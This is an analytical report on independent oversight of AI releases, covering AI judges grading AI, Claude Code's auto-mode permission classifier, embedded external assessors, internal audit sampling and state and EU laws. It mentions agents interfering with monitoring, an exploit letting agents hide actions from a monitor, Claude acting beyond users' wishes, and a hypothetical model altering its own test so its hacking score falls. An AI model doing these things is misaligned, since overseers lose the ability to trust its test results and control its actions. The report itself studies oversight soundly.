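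When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better. SynthAVE's panel beat each of its members, so panels can help, but its 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. If three models approve Heron, the developer should not record three independent approvals.

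### Claude's part in testing Claude

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a model with harmful goals could influence the tests of its own abilities.

A model can also distort a test without having harmful goals. Suppose one of Heron's hacking tests keeps crashing, and the night before a deadline an engineer asks Heron to fix it. Heron changes the program to count every crash as a failed attack. The test now runs smoothly, and Heron's hacking score falls below the danger threshold, although some of the crashes happened because its attack was working. The engineer sees a short, tidy change and accepts it. Anthropic has warned that teams under time pressure may accept code they don't fully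 understand.

Anthropic gave two reasons why it did not consider the risk significant with Opus 4.6. It thought models trained with its current methods were unlikely to have coherent, dangerous goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is partly circular if it relies on any tests that the model helped to repair. Neither reason applies to an honest mistake like Heron's.

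The card describes several general safeguards. An internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticised the report on the model's capabilities before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made their decision, and outsiders also tested the model. Anthropic wrote that it was monitoring the risk of Claude working on its own tests and "developing mitigations", but did not say what these were.

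Anthropic's automated tests could no longer clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the company's threshold for AI research at the time, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The company therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do this. Their answers were more independent of Claude than a test score would have been, but the respondents worked for the company that wanted to release it. METR, which took its own measurements of Opus 4.6 for its review that March, was more independent of both Claude and Anthropic.

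Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, objected to Claude models carrying out so much of the evaluation, according to Mowshowitz. *Claude Opus 4.6*, an online summary of Anthropic's system cards, reports that Opus 4.6 later served as a grader and transcript reviewer in the tests of its more capable successor, Claude Mythos Preview. Using an older model avoids having the new one grade itself, but both come from the same developer, and the older model may not recognise a clever attack.

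In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from releasing the model remained low. Confidence in that conclusion should depend partly on how much of the testing Claude did and who checked its work. OpenAI has reported that agents it used internally interfered with monitoring, so the risk of a model tampering with its own checks is not purely theoretical. A developer could keep an untouched copy of the test software and have someone with no launch deadline use it to rerun a sample of the tests.

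### Permission to stop asking

Claude Code originally asked its user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, so each request was a small gate with the user as reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people had stopped reading them. But the same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they reviewed a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones.

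Many users had also given standing permission. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the requests, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude not to ask again about commands in the shell, the program that carries out typed instructions. Almost half had created rules that let Claude run some shell commands without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. Users who give such permission are skipping later requests before they know what the agent will do.

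Auto mode replaces the user with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each of the agent's actions. In the version that Anthropic first described, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it came from the same developer and model family as the agent it checked. Anthropic made it more independent by limiting its input to the user's messages and the agent's commands. This excludes the agent's explanations, which might persuade the classifier to allow a dangerous command, and the web pages and files the agent has read, where an attacker could have hidden instructions. Anthropic found that the classifier performed worse when given the excluded material.

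The classifier's quick first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower second check reconsiders them. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the two checks together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But they missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

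Auto mode also lets the agent edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier, because the user can review and undo those edits later. An independent stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that some risky changes got through this way. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the overall miss rate as 81% across 128 scenarios. The test used deliberately ambiguous tasks, so this rate is weak evidence about ordinary work, but it shows how much the result depends on clear instructions.

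The best argument for auto mode comes from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, testers received a request to approve an obviously dangerous command, and the classifier judged the same commands separately.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A second reviewer has to be attentive as well as independent. The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89.0%, and their misses were almost independent, with a correlation of about 0.09. But requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%, because the testers approved nearly everything.

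Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when it runs longer without interruption. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, and a careful engineer working on her own company's database would probably do better than 13.6%. Anthropic also reports that flagged sessions with manual approval were more than twice as likely as flagged auto-mode sessions to contain serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But a model graded that harm, and users who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

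An outside check supports part of Anthropic's case. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. Apollo then tried further attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets of attacks, the share that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that this now applies to every plan. A project's settings files cannot switch auto mode on, so someone who shares a project can't use them to turn it on for everyone who opens it. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops, so the gate is closed by default.

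Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. One reason to keep these review requests rare is that testers in the experiment refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests.

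## Outside assessors and internal audit

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside a developer with access close to that of its own staff. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Until then, outside assessors had mostly tested models shortly before release, using the kind of access customers have.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why such tests miss a lot. A model used inside the company can do harm long before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Many risks also depend on the company's practices, such as whether its monitors cover every model in use and how staff respond to a worrying alert. Assessors can't learn about these practices by sending questions to a finished model. Apollo was hoping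 to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the argument, but OpenAI's own account of the summer supports Apollo's case.

The pledges did not specify the terms. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al.), published nine days later, recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way for evaluators to escalate their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

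OpenAI published its own principles on September 22. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted outsiders to examine its safety cases for training, testing, internal use and release. They would ask whether the evidence held up and whether the team had followed the conditions in the safety case. The second question is the one that matters for a release gate. Developers would get time to fix problems before assessors published them, and could ask for redactions.

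### OpenAI's four agreements

In a post of November 16, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named its first four assessors. Mowshowitz quotes most of the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the company's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
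| Transluce, a research lab | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | Models during training, to find and fix unwanted behaviour | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will publish some findings |

Assessors get deeper access than customers do. Depending on the task, they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But each assessor's access is limited to an agreed scope. Apollo's covers particular claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites TechCrunch. OpenAI may withhold material that is technically hard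 to provide, risky for security or commercially valuable, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

The rules on talking to staff are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined.

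Suppose an engineer at Heron's developer wants to tell an assessor that the safety committee never met before the July launch. Under rules like Apollo's, the assessor would have to involve the company before hearing the details. The engineer would lose his anonymity before he could explain his concern, and might then decide not to explain it.

The terms on which outside assessors can publish their findings have improved quickly. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents from July 21 to August 11. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and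 the two groups could not independently disclose the redactions. In November, OpenAI agreed not to ask Apollo Research for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable, and to let Apollo explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits an essential part of the agreement.

That summer pilot was small, but it found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. It ended seven weeks before OpenAI restarted training on October 1, so the company could have used the findings to prepare.

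None of the four assessments covers decisions to release a model. The closest is a second Transluce engagement, intended by both sides for early 2027, which would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results are used in release decisions. Mowshowitz objects that no assessor has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. In September, OpenAI had listed part of that job as work it wanted outsiders to do, namely asking whether teams kept to the conditions of their safety cases.

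### Employee-like access

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. She said employees matter because "they help you find your blind spots." A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had also listed protection against blind spots as one purpose of outside assessments.

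Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI's own footnote supports part of the criticism. In it, the company conceded that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

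OpenAI replied in a statement to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools its researchers use. The company presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord of September 2026. According to Mowshowitz, it did not mention Altman's pledge.

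The critics are right about the pledge, because an employee can ask any colleague a question and read the discussion that led to a launch, and none of the assessors can. But a restricted pilot is a reasonable way to begin. Nathan Calvin of Encode called METR's task extremely narrow but also described the four projects as reasonable collaborations. Apollo has the right to list what it could not assess, so outsiders can see whether the gaps persist. If the same ones appear in its second report as in its first, the limits were probably not just early problems with a new arrangement.

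### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic appears to have gone further, at least with METR, by promising six METR employees nearly the same access as its own staff. But broad access has not yet produced a report that readers can check, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's assessment of the pace of Anthropic's research.

METR has also been free to publish unfavorable findings. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* of May 8, 2026, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR thought the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the sample size, the framing and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR added that it had not examined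 whether Anthropic was right to keep the underlying evidence out of the report.

Those reviews concern how dangerous the models are. Anthropic's scaling policy requires a yearly outside check of procedures, which is closer to an audit of a release gate than anything in OpenAI's four agreements.

### Three dismissed researchers

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, and Balesni had worked on alignment tests and the investigation. According to Mowshowitz, the ostensible reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration.

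A week later, in October, Korbak and colleagues wrote to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They deny leaking material for an article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They write that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules as they stood at the time. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable to people. By their account, he removed sensitive details before sharing anything and kept directors and senior executives informed.

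An executive had given Wang access to an email account for recruiting. According to the letter, IT staff failed to remove the access when she asked, she opened a sensitive message by accident, and she told the executive within minutes. The three also mention rumours about a shared board-level memo, and say nobody at OpenAI had put that allegation to them.

All of this comes from people defending their reputations, and OpenAI does not appear to have published evidence that outsiders could use to check it. Two points remain in dispute: whether the company's rules at the time prohibited what Korbak and Balesni did, and whether Wang's handling of the email was as innocent as she describes. Nobody has shown that OpenAI dismissed the three because of their views on safety.

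In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026), OpenAI promises to protect employees from retaliation for raising concerns in good faith. The promise may not cover a case like this one, where the reported reason for dismissal was sharing information. A company can keep such a promise and still dismiss a critic for something else, and colleagues will find it hard to tell whether that was the real reason. The three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

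This kind of fear weakens a gate even when every dismissal is justified. Suppose an evaluator on Heron's team thinks each serious objection carries a 5% risk of losing her job. If she raises ten, her total risk is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. She may still speak up about an obvious danger, but she will probably stay quiet about doubtful cases, which most need a second opinion.

A developer could reduce the fear by requiring written reasons and the consent of a board committee before it dismisses anyone who reviews models. The committee could still approve the dismissal of an employee who had leaked secrets. This rule would have let the Safety and Security Committee ask the three researchers about their concerns before they left.

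The dismissals also affect the outside assessors. An engineer approved by OpenAI to speak to Apollo knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after work that brought them close to outside groups, so she may keep her answers short. The letter asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations, and to keep Altman's pledge of employee-like access. After the November announcement, all three said the company was retreating from that pledge. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access that he thought Altman had already promised.

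### Tracing a release back to its evidence

An embedded assessor mostly asks whether a model is dangerous or a safeguard works, while an auditor of a gate asks whether the company did what its rules required before it went ahead. Internal audit suits that work because the auditors are permanent and the company already trusts them with secrets. Schuett argued in 2024 that an internal audit team could give an AI developer's board a more accurate picture of the risks and of how well managers handle them, and suggested that it could also receive reports from whistleblowers. The engineer at Heron's developer could then have reported to someone who does not have to call management first.

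The head of audit needs to report to the board's audit committee, which should set her budget and pay and decide whether she keeps her job. Otherwise, the chief executive could quietly punish her for an awkward finding. She also needs a standing right of access to documents, systems and staff, because if she had to ask the launch team for each file, the team could control what she sees.

In December, an auditor checks the July release of a model called Heron. She first uses the company's servers to list every model that answered customers that year, with dates, because a list from the safety team would contain only the releases that team knew about. Heron went live on July 14, and she finds a sign-off dated July 13. Anyone can type a date into a document, so she checks the timestamp in the system that stored the sign-off. She then confirms that the person who signed had the authority to sign.

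Next she compares the cryptographic fingerprint of the model on the servers with that of the model the evaluators tested, a check that Gomez and colleagues also suggest. The fingerprints differ because the company fine-tuned Heron again on July 9, three days after the tests ended. Someone may have decided, with good reason, that the change was harmless, so she looks for a record of that decision.

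The safety case lists Heron's score on the hacking tests as 31%. The auditor counts the attempts in the raw logs herself, including the ones that crashed. She reads the conditions attached to the sign-off, which include a new filter for dangerous requests, and checks the server records to see whether it was running on July 14. Finally, she interviews the reviewers separately and asks what evidence they requested and didn't get.

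The auditor does not have to decide whether Heron was safe. If the filter came on two days late, the release broke the rules and the board should know, even if nothing happened. If the release followed the rules and Heron still turned out to be dangerous, the fault lies in the rules or the reviewers' judgement, which calls for a different remedy.

### How many launches to check

A developer may make thousands of smaller changes a year, such as new instructions for a model or adjustments to a filter, and no auditor can trace each one. She can check a random sample. Suppose 5% of the changes skipped a required review. Each change she draws has a 95% chance of being one that went through review, so the chance that a sample of n changes contains at least one skip is:

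1 − 0.95ⁿ

For 59 changes this comes to 1 − 0.0485, or about 95%. The formula assumes that the total number of changes is much larger than the sample. When it is, the sample size an auditor needs depends far more on the rate of skipping than on the total, and is about 59 for either 5,000 or 50,000 changes.

| Share of changes that skipped review | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance that a sample of 59 finds one |
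|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 99.8% |
| 5% | 59 | 95% |
| 2% | 149 | 70% |
| 1% | 299 | 45% |

An auditor who finds no skipped reviews in a random sample can't report that everybody complied. If 200 of 10,000 changes skipped review, a random sample of 59 would miss all of them 30% of the time. After a clean sample of that size, she can tell the board that the skip rate is probably below 5%. This assumes that she recognises every skip she sees. If she misses one in five because the sign-off was backdated, she needs to sample 74 changes to have the same chance of finding a skip.

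There are few enough major releases to check every one. Suppose the company made twelve in a year and one, possibly Heron, skipped the gate. A random sample of six would miss it half the time.

Random sampling also gives a change to a button's colour the same chance of selection as a new hacking tool. An auditor should therefore add cases chosen on suspicion, such as launches in the week after a competitor's, or changes that the team described as minor or experimental. She should leave these out when she estimates the overall rate, because they would make the company look worse than it is. Before doing any sampling, she should check that the list of changes is complete, because neither method can find a change that is missing from it.

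### After the finding

If the auditor reports that Heron's filter came on late, someone has to own the repair and have a deadline for it, and the auditor has to test the result. If the deadline passes without a repair, she should tell the board herself rather than leave it to the manager who missed it. The test matters because staff can record a problem as closed when nobody has fixed it, as NASA's booster staff did with the O-ring problem.

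AI developers' outside assessors often can't check whether the problems they found have been fixed. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability they found that affected its live safeguards, but the two groups said they had not verified the fixes. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a similar case at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem in GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute could not properly test whether the final version worked. A fix that only the developer has checked may work, but the public has to rely on the developer's word for it.

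### AI Assurance Levels

Companies can describe very different amounts of checking as an independent assessment. AVERI, an organisation that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, proposed a scale to tell them apart. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI's founding framework had 47 co-authors and defined four AI Assurance Levels, each offering more assurance than the one before. At level 1, auditors examine a system within a limited time. At level 4, they continuously verify the developer's claims, using methods that should work even if the developer tries to deceive them.

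The November agreements look closer to the bottom of this scale than the top, because they last weeks or months and cover what OpenAI agreed to show. For example, OpenAI has promised Apollo not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. A level 4 auditor would need some way to check whether OpenAI was keeping that promise, perhaps by drawing her own samples from the company's logs.

The scale would make outside reports easier to compare, and a board could set a level as a target. However, the level does not indicate whether the result was good. A developer could fail a level 3 audit, and that result would be more useful to know than a favourable report at level 1.

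### Who pays the auditor

METR does not accept payment for any of its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. This removes one reason to please a developer, but METR still depends on developers for access. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether it pays the other three assessors.

Goodfire's position is the most awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He also thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work. A founder who has turned down that much money may be hard to pressure, but Goodfire might receive another offer. That makes it a less than obvious choice to judge whether OpenAI broke its own rules, though nobody has asked it to do so.

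Few charities could fund a full audit at every developer for years. If developers pay for their own audits, the auditors' independence suffers less when managers can't stop the payments. The board's audit committee could choose the auditor and sign a contract for several years at a fixed fee, much as Meta pays in advance for its Oversight Board. Or all the developers could pay into a common fund whose administrators assign the auditors. This would make auditors even less dependent on the developers they audit, but competitors would have to agree on who runs the fund.

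### Too few auditors

The same few organisations keep appearing in these cases. METR has reviewed both OpenAI and Anthropic, and METR and Redwood could each spare one researcher for the summer pilot. In December 2026, six companies that had signed the White House Accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If each company used a team the size of Apollo's year-round, together they would need 36 people who understand the technology and don't work for a developer.

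Developers and outside assessors recruit from the same pool. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, and Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. Moves like these spread knowledge, but they also mean that an assessor may be examining the work of a friend or a future employer. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are sensible but shrink an already small pool.

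AI can do some of the reading, but this carries the same risks as any use of AI reviewers. Ryan Greenblatt, who relied on AI agents to read the Hugging Face logs, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones.

The shortage is less serious for auditing a release gate than for testing a model. Any experienced auditor can match a list of releases with a list of sign-offs, check timestamps and follow up on an overdue fix. The auditor needs an AI specialist's help with Heron's raw hacking results, but perhaps for a few days rather than four months.

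### Security objections to deep access

Developers worry that people who work inside one company will carry its secrets to another, as Reuters has reported. The concern is legitimate for commercial reasons and also for safety, because model weights could be stolen.

Working on site reduces the danger. In the summer pilot, OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. Charnock and colleagues argue that a developer can give embedded people deeper access, under stronger controls than it could impose on outsiders working elsewhere. For some tests, neither side has to reveal its secrets. Google DeepMind staff wrote that under one arrangement "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". MINT Research describes a confidential biosecurity test in which the secure computation took just over a minute.

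How much secrecy these objections justify depends on what the assessor is looking for. To search a model for hidden goals, Apollo needs training data and checkpoints, which are among the most valuable things a developer owns. An auditor checking whether Heron went through its gate needs the list of releases, the sign-offs, the committee's minutes and the server records. She might also need to read the Slack channel where the team planned the launch, which she could do on a company laptop in the company's office. None of this would let a rival copy the model. The case for secrecy is therefore weakest for the records of release decisions, which none of OpenAI's first four assessments covers.

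## Laws and agreements that require independent checks

OpenAI and Anthropic invited their outside assessors and set many of the terms. Governments have begun to require some checks by law. As of early December 2026, the European Union and California had rules in force on large AI developers' safety procedures, and New York's were due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois had passed the first US law to require an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. None of these laws requires a developer to get outside approval before releasing a model.

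### California's duty to follow a published framework

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires these companies to write, publish and comply with a safety framework for catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident involving their model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

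The framework has to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. That comes close to requiring a gate before each. But the company chooses the reviewers and decides whether an unfavourable review stops anything. It could probably publish a framework under which the chief executive reads a two-page summary and decides alone. If the company instead promises that a committee will approve every release, it breaks the law if it skips the committee.

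SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to using third parties for assessment and to disclose, in its report on each new model, how much they were involved. A company seems to be able to comply even if it reports no third-party involvement.

SB 53 is stricter about timing. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than the day it deploys a new model, which means the day it makes the model available for use by anyone outside the company. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experiment" in March 2025 and published its first safety report three weeks later. If SB 53 had been in force and had covered that model, calling the release an experiment would not have been enough to justify the delay. The law exempts releases whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, but it would have been hard to argue that this was the primary purpose once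 every user of the free Gemini app had access.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Employees can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that they can recover their lawyers' fees. This protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who learned that Heron's safety committee had never met would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

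Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the Hugging Face attack might not have qualified. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

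### A threshold raised four days before launch

Suppose Heron's developer has a framework that requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 30% or more on the hacking tests. Heron scores 31%, and the safeguards will take two months to build. On July 10 the company raises the threshold to 35%, and on July 14 it releases Heron.

SB 53 does not forbid this. The company has to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of the change, so the public may not see either until August 9, almost four weeks after the launch. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance. If the company announced on July 14 that Heron met its framework while its website still showed the 30% threshold, the attorney general could argue that the announcement was misleading. The company would avoid this risk by posting the new threshold on July 10 with a sentence about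 improved tests. Anthropic's own policy is stricter because it requires publication by the day a change takes effect.

SB 53 requires a company to keep its own promises, while other laws set the standard themselves. If a regulator had set the threshold at 30%, releasing Heron without the safeguards would be illegal whatever the company's framework required. In aviation, for example, Boeing could not rewrite the FAA's requirements for the 737 MAX. The drawback is that officials must choose a threshold for a test that may be out of date within a year, and then keep revising that threshold.

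A law that enforces promises can also discourage companies from making them. Suppose one developer promises an outside test before every release and misses one, while another promises only to "consider outside input where appropriate" and never commissions a test. The first may owe $1 million and the second nothing, although the first has done far more checking. Lawyers editing a company's framework therefore have a reason to make its promises vaguer.

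A bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This rule could have made a release illegal in itself, though a court would first have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed that version and replaced it with one that lacks the rule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the required frameworks and release reports as identical to California's.

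Fines under the RAISE Act can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and can write detailed rules, so the requirements may still change.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act comes closer to setting a standard. Since August 2025 it has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to test them, to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and to report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance by other means.

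Under the code's safety and security chapter, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The company makes this determination itself, using criteria it wrote. It sends a report on the model to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time of release, but doesn't have to wait for a reply.

The chapter also requires companies to assign responsibility for risk in a way that resembles the Three Lines Model. A board committee or another independent body oversees the risks, and managers are responsible for the risks their work creates. A senior executive supports and monitors those managers, and this executive does not also run research or product development. Someone such as the head of internal audit assures the board that the process works. At Heron's developer, the head of research could not also be the executive who monitors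 the risks of Heron's training.

Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. A company can skip this outside testing if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few assessors are available, companies could end up using the second exception often. A company that wanted to use it could offer terms that no serious evaluator would accept, so the AI Office would need to see the offer as well as the result of the search.

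The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or order the company to withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

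If Heron's developer had signed the code, it could still raise its threshold from 30% to 35%, but it would have to send the AI Office the new framework within five business days. The Commission could then conclude that Heron's risks were too high under the Act, even though Heron met the new threshold. The laws described here give no American state official a comparable power.

### Annual audits in Illinois

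The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), enacted in July 2026, copies most of the framework rules in California's SB 53, including the 30-day deadline for publishing a change. From January 1, 2028, it also requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit whether the developer complied. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

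Because the law requires the company to follow its own framework, the auditor has to check whether it did. The report must describe any material deviation and the reason for it. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. An auditor could report that Heron had a safety committee but that the head of product regularly overrode it.

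Auditors get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require them to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditors' report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency are also entitled only to a redacted copy, although another part of the law protects any unredacted version they hold from public-records requests.

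The audit cannot stop a release. Suppose Heron's developer skips its gate in February 2028, hires an auditor in November and receives the report the following March. The public then learns of the skip in April 2029, 14 months after the launch, when the company may already have replaced Heron with a newer model. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) fairly describes the law as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work, though the demonstration comes after the release.

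Under SB 315, from January 1, 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the company pays a fee. A developer that operates without one can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The statement does not address whether the model is safe. As in California, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day of release, but nobody outside the company has to approve it.

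The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An audit by a team of specialists could easily cost more than $1 million, so a company could save money by skipping the first audit and paying the fine. But it would be openly breaking the law, which should worry its customers and directors more than the fine. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million.

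### Who counts as independent

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that regulate AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may check whether a company has the internal controls that state law requires. The final text, available in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines independence in more detail than the Illinois law does.

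| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| Fees | Must not depend on the result | Reasonable pay allowed |
| Auditing one's own work | Not specifically banned | Banned |
| Former employees of the developer | Report must disclose conflicts of interest | Barred for 12 months if they had a material role in what the audit covers |
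| Taking a job with the developer | Report must disclose conflicts of interest | Banned while taking part in the audit |

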